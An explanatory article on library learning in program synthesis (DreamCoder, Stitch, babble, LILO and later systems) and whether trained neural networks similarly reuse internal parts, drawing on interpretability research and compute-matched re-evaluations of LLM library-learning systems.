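# Library learning in program synthesis as a model of how neural networks acquire reusable parts

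## Reusable parts in programs and in neural networks

Library learning is a technique in program synthesis, the branch of computer science that builds software to write programs. A synthesizer that uses it solves many tasks, finds code that its solutions share, and stores that code as a library of new functions that later programs can use. A neural network also handles many tasks, using one stored set of numbers. Researchers disagree about how far training gives it a comparable set of internal parts that each serve many purposes.

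A programmer whose application sorts lists in ten places can write one sorting function and call it ten times, or she can paste the sorting code into each place. Both versions pass the same tests and look the same to users, but the version with a single function is easier to change. If the sort puts accented letters in the wrong place, she can correct the function once and repair all ten lists. If she pasted the code, she has to find and correct ten copies, and any copy she misses keeps the fault. To sort an eleventh list, she needs only one more line to call the function, rather than another block of pasted code.

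*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017) found that inconsistent changes to copied code were very frequent in commercial and open-source systems and had caused a significant number of faults. The harm depends on who maintains the code. In three Java systems at one company, *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found faults in 17% of the copies that had come to differ, but the developers had changed most of these copies together and so repaired half of the faults consistently. Duplication is also easy to overlook, even when the source code is visible. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI coding agents wrote more redundant code than human developers, meaning code that does the same job as existing code but is written differently, yet human reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents' work.

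A language model may have to alphabetize names, rank prices or arrange events by date, all of which involve putting things in order. Training could give it one ordering mechanism that it uses in every context (reuse), a separate mechanism for each context (duplication), or a mixture of the two. Test scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that the programmer's tests could not.

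### Writing programs from examples

In program synthesis from examples, the user supplies inputs with the outputs they should produce, such as [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3], and the synthesizer searches for a program that fits every pair. It builds candidate programs from primitives, which are basic operations such as taking the first element of a list or comparing two numbers. A function call runs a function on particular values, called arguments. In the call *sort(prices, descending)*, the arguments are the list and the direction. A program can reuse one function in many places because the function's steps stay fixed while the arguments vary.

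Program length is the main obstacle to the search. With *b* functions to choose from at each step and *d* steps in the program, there are roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup> candidates. Ten functions and 32 steps give 10<sup>32</sup> candidates, far too many to try, while 30 functions and five steps give about 24 million. A library therefore shrinks the search, because it adds some options at each step but removes many steps. The step counts here come from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which reports a sorting program that makes five calls to learned functions and would need 32 calls if written only in primitives.

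A library-learning synthesizer has an objective that directly rewards sharing code and an explicit step that does the sharing. Neural network training has no obvious equivalent of either.

### What training changes in a network

A neural network computes its output from its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of adjustable numbers *W*, called the weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function *g*, which gives *g*(*xW*). The result is a list of numbers called the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, much like the text of a program, while the activations change with every input, like the values of a program's variables while it runs.

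Training usually starts from random weights. The training loss, *L*, is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Gradient descent works out, for each weight *w*, how *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this update a great many times.

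A loss that measures only errors contains no term for the number of parts. A network with one ordering mechanism and a network with three have the same loss if their outputs agree, and plain gradient descent has no stage that compares mechanisms and merges matching ones. If networks tend to share parts, the tendency has to come from the architecture, the data or the way the updates behave. Training can also hide duplication, as the Java developers did. As long as the data exercise every copy, gradient descent corrects every copy and keeps them consistent, but they can diverge in contexts that the data left out.

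*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. It describes the field as driven by the hypothesis that generalization, meaning success on inputs outside the training examples, "arises from shared computation".

Most of the language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layers as a series of additions to these vectors. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and two kinds of component add to it:

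- An attention head moves information between positions. For position *i* it computes a weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and adds Σ<sub>*j*≤*i*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub> W<sub>OV</sub>* to the stream, where *W<sub>OV</sub>* is a table of weights belonging to that head.
- A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and adds *g*(*xW*<sub>in</sub>)*W*<sub>out</sub>.

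A final table of weights turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that every component adds its output to a common stream, so it can influence any later component, not only those in the next layer. This allows sharing, so a head that identifies the repeated name in a sentence could supply that result to dozens of later components. But while a program can call a function from any line, each component in a standard transformer runs at one fixed point in the sequence of layers. If a task needs the same operation early and again late in a single pass, the network must have two copies of it. The architecture may therefore cause some duplication, whatever gradient descent would otherwise favour.

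### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers must define a part before they can tell whether it is shared. Single neurons are a poor choice. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Tasks involving cats and tasks involving cars both use this neuron, but it does no common job for them, so the overlap is not reuse. Attention heads can mix unrelated roles in the same way, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse a unit. Much of the field therefore works with features. A feature is a pattern of activity, often a weighted combination of neurons, that represents a property such as the presence of a curve.

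A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In practice, researchers often use a looser standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as any small subset of a model's components and connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, or at least achieve a good part of its performance.

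Two kinds of experiment test what a component does. In ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activity with zeros or with its average value and checks what the network can no longer do. In patching, the replacement comes from a run of the same network on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activity with the saved version. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the components that carry information about the language.

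If the Colosseum sentence is the normal case, copying a component's activity from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore "Rome". Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, particularly when a network has backup components. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should answer "Mary", and attention heads called name movers are responsible for much of that output. When an experimenter ablates one of them, backup heads that normally do little take over, so the ablation can make an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

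A function is useful in many places because it behaves the same way in each of them. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that patching one network component at a time generally cannot establish this, because it does not show whether the component's effect would stay the same if another component changed. Testing that requires intervening on both components. Kadu and colleagues did so in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the sentences about John and Mary. They changed a head that feeds into a name mover and measured how much the name mover's effect changed. In the median run, it changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is encouraging for this pair of heads, but the result is exploratory and covers a single connection.

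Circuits can also differ in their connections when the underlying computation is the same. Makou and colleagues had five language models copy sequences of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search returned 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens contained different connections from those for common ones. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As far as the tests could detect, the search had picked different subsets of one computation. Whether the circuits for two tasks overlap is weak evidence of whether a model reuses the same parts for both.

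### Shared detectors in an image classifier

Olah and colleagues made one of the best-known early observations of shared parts in InceptionV1. In an early layer, they found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each to a particular orientation. To check this interpretation, they showed the network artificial images of curves, which activated the neurons as expected. When they rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped responding and its neighbour in the family began to respond. They also built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

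Olah and colleagues then followed the connections forward and found that later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature all take input from the curve detectors. They call such later neurons "clients" of the earlier ones. Deeper in the network, neurons detect recognizable objects. One detects cars by combining wheels in the lower part of its field of view with windows in the upper part, and others detect dog heads from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The car and dog-head detectors both receive input, through intermediate layers, from the same early edge and curve detectors.

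The network's wiring explains much of this library-like sharing. Every route from the pixels to any category passes through the same early layers. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, and the network distinguishes a thousand categories, so if each category had its own detectors, it would get about one neuron. Sharing at this level was therefore close to unavoidable, and we can learn little from it about what gradient descent does when there is room for separate copies.

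The same network also contains many copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count ten rotated versions of the curve detector, whose weights follow the same pattern turned to different angles. They compare this to finding "the same inlined function repeated throughout the code". Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. For dog heads, Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, that run through three layers before joining in neurons that respond to either.

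InceptionV1 has no operation that applies one detector at ten angles, so separate neurons were the straightforward way to cover them. Their presence does not establish that gradient descent prefers copying. Olah and colleagues note that when a network has a separate weight for every connection between pixels and neurons, its first layer learns the same edge filters over and over at different places in the image. InceptionV1 doesn't need those copies because it is a convolutional network, which applies one set of weights at every position. That sharing came from the engineers who chose the design. Evidence about gradient descent itself has to come from cases where the architecture permits both sharing and copying, and researchers have devised tests of reuse for such cases.

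### What is at stake for learned goals

A learned goal is an outcome that a trained network's behaviour consistently brings about, including in situations unlike its training. For example, an agent might learn to collect a coin in mazes where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Training might produce a narrow habit of moving right, or a goal assembled from parts that the agent also uses for other purposes, such as a mechanism for locating objects and one for planning a route. Both earn the same score in training. If the coin is moved to the left, an agent with the habit moves away from it, while an agent with the assembled goal should still reach it.

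Reuse would not ensure that the agent pursues the intended goal. If training had attached the same planning mechanism to yellow objects in general, the agent would competently pursue yellow objects in unfamiliar mazes. Such a target is a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Reuse also affects how errors can be corrected, much as it does for the programmer with ten lists. Further training that alters a shared mechanism could change every behaviour that depends on it, including some that nobody meant to change, whereas correcting one separate copy would leave the others unchanged.

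## How a program synthesizer learns a library

DreamCoder, the system that wrote the sorting program with five library calls, starts with a set of tasks and a small language of primitives. It produces a library of functions built from those primitives and a neural network that predicts which functions will help with a given task. Ellis and colleagues typically gave it 100 to 200 tasks from one domain, such as processing lists of numbers. The tasks need to range from easy to hard and use the same kinds of operations, because DreamCoder takes functions from its solutions to easy tasks and uses them to solve harder ones.

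DreamCoder repeats three phases. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, moves code that the solutions share into the library, and trains the network to guide the next search. Ellis and colleagues call these phases waking, abstraction sleep and dream sleep. The names come from the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method for training neural networks.

### Waking: the search for solutions

Suppose a task pairs the input [7, 2, 3] with the output [4, 3, 8], and [3, 8] with [9, 4]. A correct program adds one to every number and reverses the list. During waking, DreamCoder generates candidate programs, starting with those the network rates most likely, and runs each on the inputs to check whether the outputs match. It keeps up to five solutions for each task, which gives the next phase more chances to find shared code.

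All three phases serve one objective. DreamCoder looks for the library *D* and the usage weights *θ* that make this quantity as large as possible:

*J*(*D*, *θ*) = P[*D*, *θ*] · ∏<sub>*x*∈*X*</sub> Σ<sub>*ρ*</sub> P[*x* | *ρ*] · P[*ρ* | *D*, *θ*]

Here *X* is the set of tasks, *x* is one task and *ρ* is a program. The usage weights are separate from the weights of the neural network. There is one for each library function, and it sets how often that function is likely to appear in a program. The three factors do different work:

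- P[*D*, *θ*] scores the library before any task comes into play. Smaller libraries score higher.
- P[*x* | *ρ*] measures how well a program fits a task. For tasks given as inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program gets every output right and 0 otherwise.
- P[*ρ* | *D*, *θ*] is the chance of producing the program by drawing functions at random from the library according to their usage weights. A program that makes a few calls to common functions scores higher than one that makes many calls to rare functions.

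The sum runs over all programs that could solve a task, and the product runs over all tasks, so a library scores well when it makes solutions to all the tasks probable. The full sum would include infinitely many programs, so DreamCoder counts only the solutions it has stored. It raises the score during waking by finding better programs with the library fixed, and during abstraction sleep by changing the library with the stored solutions fixed.

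### Abstraction sleep: refactoring to expose shared code

Solutions to different tasks often do similar things in code that looks different. DreamCoder deals with this by running function application backwards. Let *double* be the function that takes *x* and returns *x* + *x*. Applying it to 5 replaces *x* with 5, giving 5 + 5. DreamCoder starts with 5 + 5 and finds the functions that could have produced it from the argument 5. There are four, because each 5 could be either the argument or a fixed part of the function: *x* + *x*, *x* + 5, 5 + *x* and 5 + 5. Only *x* + *x* can also produce 1 + 1. With that function in the library, (1 + 1) × (5 + 5) can be rewritten as *double*(1) × *double*(5).

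Ellis and colleagues give a harder example with two programs that process a list. One doubles every number and the other subtracts one from every number. Each program is recursive, which means that it handles the first element and then calls itself on the rest of the list:

- Doubling: if the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise put *first* + *first* at the front of the result for the rest.
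- Subtracting: if the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise put *first* − 1 at the front of the result for the rest.

Both programs go through the list in the same way, but the code that does so contains different arithmetic in each. DreamCoder runs function application backwards, which turns *first* + *first* into *f*(*first*), where *f* doubles a number, and *first* − 1 into *f*(*first*), where *f* subtracts one. It then moves *f* out of the recursive code and makes it an argument. The remaining code is identical in both programs and is the function programmers call *map*, which applies any given function to every element of a list. Each original program shrinks to a single call, *map*(*double*) or *map*(*subtract one*).

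This example has about 10<sup>14</sup> possible refactorings, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder instead stores them in a graph of about 10<sup>6</sup> nodes, which it can build in minutes. The graph records the alternatives at each point in a program without writing out every combination. If a program has 20 places with two alternatives each, 40 stored alternatives represent about a million programs. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of backward steps, so Ellis and colleagues normally limited the system to three.

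### When a shared function is worth its cost

Rewriting can expose far more candidate functions than a library should hold, and DreamCoder chooses among them by description length. For example, the expression 7 × (7 + 1) has five symbols if we ignore the brackets. If several programs contain the same pattern with other numbers, such as 4 × (4 + 1), we can define a function *f* that takes *n* and returns *n* × (*n* + 1). Its definition also has five symbols, if we treat all symbols as equal and ignore the binder, the notation that marks *n* as the argument. A call such as *f*(7) has two, the function's name and the number.

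If the pattern appears once, the library version takes 5 + 2 = 7 symbols, compared with 5 without the library. If it appears twice, the library version takes 9 symbols instead of 10, and if it appears ten times, 25 instead of 50. In general, *k* uses save 3*k* − 5 symbols, so the function shortens the total only if it is used at least twice.

DreamCoder's real objective replaces symbol counts with log probabilities. Ellis and colleagues show that abstraction sleep amounts to minimizing

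−log P[*D*] + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*ρ*′</sub> ( −log P[*x* | *ρ*′] P[*ρ*′ | *D*] )

where *ρ*′ can be any refactoring of the solution to task *x*. The first term is the description length of the library and the second is that of the programs. If logarithms are to base 2, a function with a probability of one half costs one bit each time a program calls it, and a function with a probability of one eighth costs three bits. Common functions are therefore cheap to call. The library term grows with the size of every function in it, and the full objective adds a fixed charge for each usage weight, so a long list of rarely used functions scores badly even if each one is short.

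Duplication is a normal intermediate stage in this process. Waking produces separate copies of the same procedure, and abstraction sleep, a phase devoted to comparing solutions across tasks, merges them afterwards. The comparison is necessary because no single task justifies writing *map*.

### Dream sleep: training the search network

Every function in the library adds an option at each step of the search, and the network narrows down which options to try. A hundred or so tasks are too few to train it well, so DreamCoder creates more by assembling random programs from the library and running them on inputs from the real tasks. Each program's inputs and outputs become a practice task. Ellis and colleagues call these practice tasks fantasies and mix them with replays, which are real tasks the system has already solved. As the library improves, the random programs become more like real solutions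 and the practice tasks become more useful.

Many different programs can solve the same task, and some waste steps, for example by adding zero to the result. DreamCoder therefore trains the network to predict only the most probable solution to each practice task, rather than the random program that generated the task. For each task, the network produces one table of probabilities, giving the chance that each function will appear as a particular argument of another. The table can rule out zero as an argument of addition while still allowing it elsewhere. In a small test with programs built from 0, 1 and addition, a network trained this way added zero in 2.5% of its samples, compared with 31.9% for a network with the same kind of table but the more usual training objective.

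### What the library contributed

Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with other methods in six domains: processing lists, editing text, drawing pictures with a simulated pen in the LOGO graphics language, planning towers of blocks, describing text patterns such as prices and phone numbers, and fitting formulas to data. After about a day of training on 20 to 100 processors, DreamCoder solved tasks it had not seen in training in an average of 54 seconds.

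The sorting program shows how much the library can shorten a search. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find the 32-call version written in primitives. After six cycles of learning, DreamCoder found a solution in under ten minutes. That solution repeatedly calls a learned function that returns the *n*th largest number in a list. This function calls other learned functions, including one that finds the maximum. DreamCoder could find the sorting program because it had already solved easier tasks that needed these functions.

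To find out which phases mattered, Ellis and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without abstraction sleep, the system could not add functions to its library. Without dream sleep, it had no network to guide the search. Neither reduced version solved more than 60% of the test tasks in LOGO graphics or tower building, while the full system solved nearly 100%. In these domains, the system needed both learned functions and a network to guide the search to solve nearly all the tasks.

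Ellis and colleagues also built two baselines, one with a network and one without, that grew their libraries by storing every complete solution as a new function. Such a system could reuse its program for doubling every number in a list, but it would not extract the *map* function, which also helps with subtracting one from every number. In every domain, DreamCoder solved at least as many test tasks as any of the alternatives, including these baselines and a plain search that ran for 24 hours on each task.

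Systems whose libraries had more layers of functions calling other functions tended to get better results (a correlation of 0.79). Depth probably improves results, but each newly solved task also gives the system more code from which to build deeper functions, so the correlation does not establish that depth caused the improvement.

In two other experiments, DreamCoder began with much less. In the first, it was given list operations, arithmetic and numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned operations on vectors, then built a general inverse-square formula, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. It solved an average of 84.3% of the tasks over five runs, and 93.3% in its best run. In the second, Ellis and colleagues supplied recursion and a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp.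 The system solved all 20 introductory programming tasks in about five days on 64 processors. It first built *fold*, a general function for combining the elements of a list, and then its counterpart *unfold*, which generates lists. It defined its other recursive functions, including *map*, using these two.

### How the methods for finding shared code developed

DreamCoder grew out of EC<sup>2</sup>, which Ellis, Morales and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Learning Libraries of Subroutines for Neurally–Guided Bayesian Program Induction*. The name stands for the system's three steps, explore, compress and compile, which correspond to searching, growing the library and training the network. EC<sup>2</sup>'s objective has the same form as DreamCoder's. The main difference is that EC<sup>2</sup> extracts library functions from fragments already visible in the solutions, leaving gaps where they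 differ. It does not first rewrite the programs to reveal structure that is not visible in their text. For example, from one program that replaces full stops with hyphens and another that replaces hyphens with commas, it can extract a function that replaces any character with any other.

Because of this omission, EC<sup>2</sup> did not find *fold* and *unfold* as a common basis in the Lisp experiment. It built 14 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and it failed on the harder tasks, which involved combining two lists element by element. Refactoring helped less elsewhere. EC<sup>2</sup> solved an average of 81.1% of the physics tasks, about three percentage points below DreamCoder, and the gains from refactoring in drawing and tower building were modest.

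Refactoring is also expensive. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, describe a system called Stitch that avoids most of the cost. Stitch does not rewrite the programs and then look for overlap. It builds a candidate function from the top down and continually checks it against the existing code. Take three programs that contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
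- 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*)
- 3 + *x* × (2 + 1)

Stitch starts with an empty pattern that matches everything. It might refine this to 3 + ?, where ? is a gap, and then to 3 + (*α* × *β*), where *α* and *β* are arguments. The finished pattern matches all three expressions.

Filling a gap makes a pattern more specific, so the new pattern can match only in places where the old one did. Stitch uses this fact to abandon unpromising candidates early. It adds up the sizes of all the pieces of code that an unfinished pattern matches, which gives a ceiling on how much any completed version could save. If the ceiling is below the saving from the best function found so far, Stitch drops the pattern and everything that could grow from it. The saving itself follows the same logic as the small count above:

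saving = (size of the old programs) − (size of the rewritten programs) − (size of the new function)

Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs that DreamCoder had produced. Stitch's libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. Stitch was also 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory. They also tested larger collections, each with 250 drawing or building programs. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with hours of computation and 256 gigabytes of memory.

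A function that shortens known programs might not help with new ones. To test this, Bowers and colleagues learned up to ten functions from 80% of each collection of programs and applied them to the remaining 20%. In a collection of drawings of nuts and bolts, the functions made the known programs 12.0 times shorter and the new ones 11.6 times shorter. The largest drop was in a collection of bridges, from 4.4 to 3.8 times. The functions had captured patterns found throughout each collection, although the new programs came from the same source as the known ones.

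Stitch is fast because it compares code as written, but this limits what it can find. On its own, it cannot learn functions that take other functions as arguments, such as *map*, so DreamCoder sometimes compressed list programs better. It also cannot match 2 × 8 with 7 × 2 as cases of doubling, because the 2 is in a different position. Bowers and colleagues found that with a small amount of refactoring before the search, Stitch learned many functions it had previously missed, in less than 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

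The system in *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) can find a shared pattern even when its parts appear in different positions. It takes a list of equations that hold in the domain, such as *X* + *Y* = *Y* + *X*. The expressions 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 have no useful pattern in common as written, but with this equation babble can treat 1 + 3 as 3 + 1 and extract the function *x* + 1. DreamCoder also considers equivalent programs, but it derives them only from function application, not from facts about arithmetic or geometry.

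To propose candidates, babble compares two expressions from the outside inwards, keeping the parts that agree and putting a variable wherever they differ. This rules out functions that are too specific to use twice and functions that are needlessly general. For 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, it proposes *x* + 1 rather than *x* + *y*, which would require each call to supply the 1 again.

A change in coding style can easily hide structure that programs share. In one example, three programs totaling 208 symbols draw regular polygons of different sizes. Some of them scale a polygon by a factor of one, which does not change the picture but gives every polygon the same form. A single function for scaled polygons can therefore reduce the total to 72 symbols, including the function itself. Deleting the redundant scaling shortens the original programs to 196 symbols, but a method that compares only the text then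 finds a worse function and ends with a total of 81. If babble is given the equation "a figure equals itself scaled by one", it recovers the better function and the total of 72.

The effect persists in the larger set of 250 nuts-and-bolts programs. Without equations, babble reduced the original collection to 2,059 symbols and a tidied version to 2,215. With equations, it reduced both to 1,744. On DreamCoder's own benchmarks, babble compressed programs more than DreamCoder did and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Whether two programs appear to share a part thus depends on which differences the comparison method ignores. The same applies to a neural network, where different circuits may implement the same computation in ways that look different.

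### Libraries that a language model can use

DreamCoder spends much of its time rediscovering ideas that programmers already know. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives part of the search to a language model, which can use what it learned from existing text and code. The system shows the model a description of the task in words, the functions in the library and some solved examples. The model proposes programs, and an ordinary search looks for others. Stitch then extracts shared functions, and a language model gives each one a name and a short description. In the text-editing tasks, Stitch extracted the expression "a or e or i or o or u", and the model named it *vowel_regex*. Later functions used *vowel_regex* to define consonants as characters that are not vowels.

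Grand and colleagues added the naming step after an unexpected failure. Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as *fn_42*, and when they gave this library to the language model, it solved fewer tasks than it had with no library. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs. The tasks involved editing text, answering questions about scenes and drawing with LOGO.

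| Method | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, numbered functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and ordinary search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO system | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

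Adding names reduced the loss in text editing, but the model still did better there without a library. Some of the names and descriptions were vague or wrong, particularly in the drawing domain. Compared with a language model and ordinary search, the full system was clearly ahead only in drawing, where its results varied too much between runs for three runs to confirm the advantage.

The libraries were much more useful to a search that used no language. Grand and colleagues froze each library and gave it to a plain search program with a fixed time limit. In drawing, the search solved 0.9% of tasks with the initial primitives, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's. In text editing, the figures were 22.0%, 41.6% and 64.3%. The plain search tries functions by running them, so meaningless names don't affect it, whereas the language model relies on names and context to judge when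 a function applies. To reuse a stored part, a system must therefore also be able to recognize where it fits. Other systems, such as LEGO-Prover for mathematical proofs and TroVE for Python programs, also use language models to build libraries as they work.

The models that Grand and colleagues used are now several generations old. More recently, *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a search modelled on Stitch to analog chip design. The system converts finished chip layouts into programs and looks for recurring constructions. A new function must save more symbols than its definition and calls add, and it must appear in at least three programs from three independent design groups. The last condition favours common practice over one team's habits. On layouts that the system had not learned from, learned functions made up 53–66% of the calls that build the layout, and the library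 shortened the programs by 69–80%.

Chu and colleagues also gave the library to four AI agents and asked them to design new layouts. The three strongest agents completed about as many tasks with the library as when they drew the geometry directly, but each completed task cost 64–77% less. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from completing 5% of the tasks to 58%. The library also contained functions written by people, so the learned functions cannot account for all of the improvement. The results still fit the original reason for having a library, which is to make solutions shorter. Without one, a strong solver can often still reach a solution at greater cost, but a weak solver may not reach it at all.

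### Compressing the past and preparing for the future

All these systems choose functions that shorten programs they already have. That works well if future tasks resemble past ones, but tasks may change over time. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when tasks change. It distinguishes retrospective compression, which chooses the functions that most shorten past solutions, from prospective compression, which chooses those expected to shorten the whole series of solutions, including future ones.

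They score a set of stored functions *H* on a set of programs *P* by the number of symbols it covers:

CU(*H*, *P*) = Σ<sub>*h*∈*H*</sub> |*h*| · occ(*h*, *P*)

Here |*h*| is the size of a function and occ(*h*, *P*) is the number of programs that contain it, not counting those where it appears only as part of another stored function. A retrospective learner maximizes this score over the programs it has written so far, while a prospective learner maximizes the expected score over the full series of tasks, given what it has seen of them.

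The two can disagree after a single task. Suppose a learner can store only one function, and its solution to the first task has six symbols and contains a four-symbol part. The next three tasks will need that part but not the whole solution. After the first task, storing the whole solution scores 6 and storing the part scores 4, so a retrospective learner stores the whole solution. Over all four tasks, the part scores 16 and the whole solution still scores 6, so a learner that correctly predicts the coming tasks would store the part from the start.

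In the experiment, people built black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few basic shapes. They could combine shapes, reflect them or invert their colours, and they could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later use. Two groups of 30 people worked through different sequences:

- In the first sequence, of 14 patterns, each new pattern extended an earlier one. Saving past solutions was a good strategy.
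- In the second, of 16 patterns, the tasks came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. The four patterns came from adding a shape to that part, subtracting one from it, overlapping it with one, and inverting the part before adding one. No pattern in a group offered a shortcut to another, so the useful thing to save was the hidden part.

Almost everyone saved helpers, and the helpers shortened their solutions. People needed about four steps per pattern in the first sequence and four and a half in the second, compared with about nine for solutions written in basic shapes and operations. The step count stayed roughly level as the patterns became more complex.

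Hernandez Cano and colleagues measured how well the most popular human helpers and those from computer models compressed the full series of patterns. In the first sequence, the human helpers and those from a retrospective model based on DreamCoder both came close to the best achievable library. In the second, the human helpers stayed close to the best achievable and compressed the series better than the retrospective model's helpers. The human helpers also did better than those written by the language model GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, whether or not it could see its earlier tasks and solutions.

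The evidence for prospective compression is indirect. None of the six models in the study predicted future tasks, so the evidence is only that these models failed to match human choices. The human library was also a composite of the helpers that people created most often. This filtered out individual mistakes, so the library may be better than a typical person's. The experiment does show that a learner can do better than the standard retrospective method when tasks have a changing but predictable structure.

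Retrospective compression is a hard problem. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing the best single helper is NP-complete even when programs are plain lists of symbols, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases efficiently. A prospective learner must also predict future tasks.

A neural network's training loss is similarly retrospective, because it measures errors only on the training data. Training does not favor a mechanism for being useful on some later kind of task. It can still produce that mechanism if the mechanism also lowers the loss on present data, much as Stitch's functions carried over to new programs from the same collections. The mix of training tasks therefore affects what a network could later reuse, as well as whether it shares parts at all.

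## How to tell whether learned parts are reused

LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two of the systems that build libraries with a language model, both solved more mathematics problems than the simpler methods their designers compared them with. Other researchers later went through the systems' proofs and programs and found that almost nothing in the libraries had been useful more than once, so reuse probably doesn't explain the better results.

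### High scores without reuse

LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Its library contains lemmas, which are proved statements that other proofs can cite much as programs call a function. One part of the system, the prover, attempts theorems with the help of retrieved lemmas, while another part proves new lemmas and tries to make old ones more useful. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the published logs of successful proofs. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and the prover received 1,233 of them in the attempts that produced these proofs. It reused only one lemma word for word, and only once. A looser search that matched only lemma names found six names that appeared in two proofs and none that appeared in three.

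A library could still help indirectly, for instance by giving the model examples to imitate. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing learned on one problem could help with another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test was small, with 12 problems and two trials.

TroVE answers competition mathematics questions by writing Python programs. For each question, a language model writes 15 programs and the system picks the most common answer. Five of the programs can use functions from a library, five create a new function, and five ignore the library. Over 3,201 questions, TroVE learned 15 functions. Its correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then switched off access to the library but kept the number of attempts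 at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two, and fell slightly in geometry.

Extra computation explains much of the systems' original advantage. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) estimated that one LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library. With equal numbers of attempts on a sample of problems, LEGO-Prover running on GPT-4o solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 23.1%. With equal computation, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%. On the full test set with a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, and equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 35.9%.

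TroVE's advantage shrank in the same way. Its designers reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for a model that wrote programs without a library. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave the plain model the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, and it reached 24%. TroVE reached 22% when they reran it and 25% after they corrected an error in how its code chose the final answer. The one-percentage-point difference was not significant.

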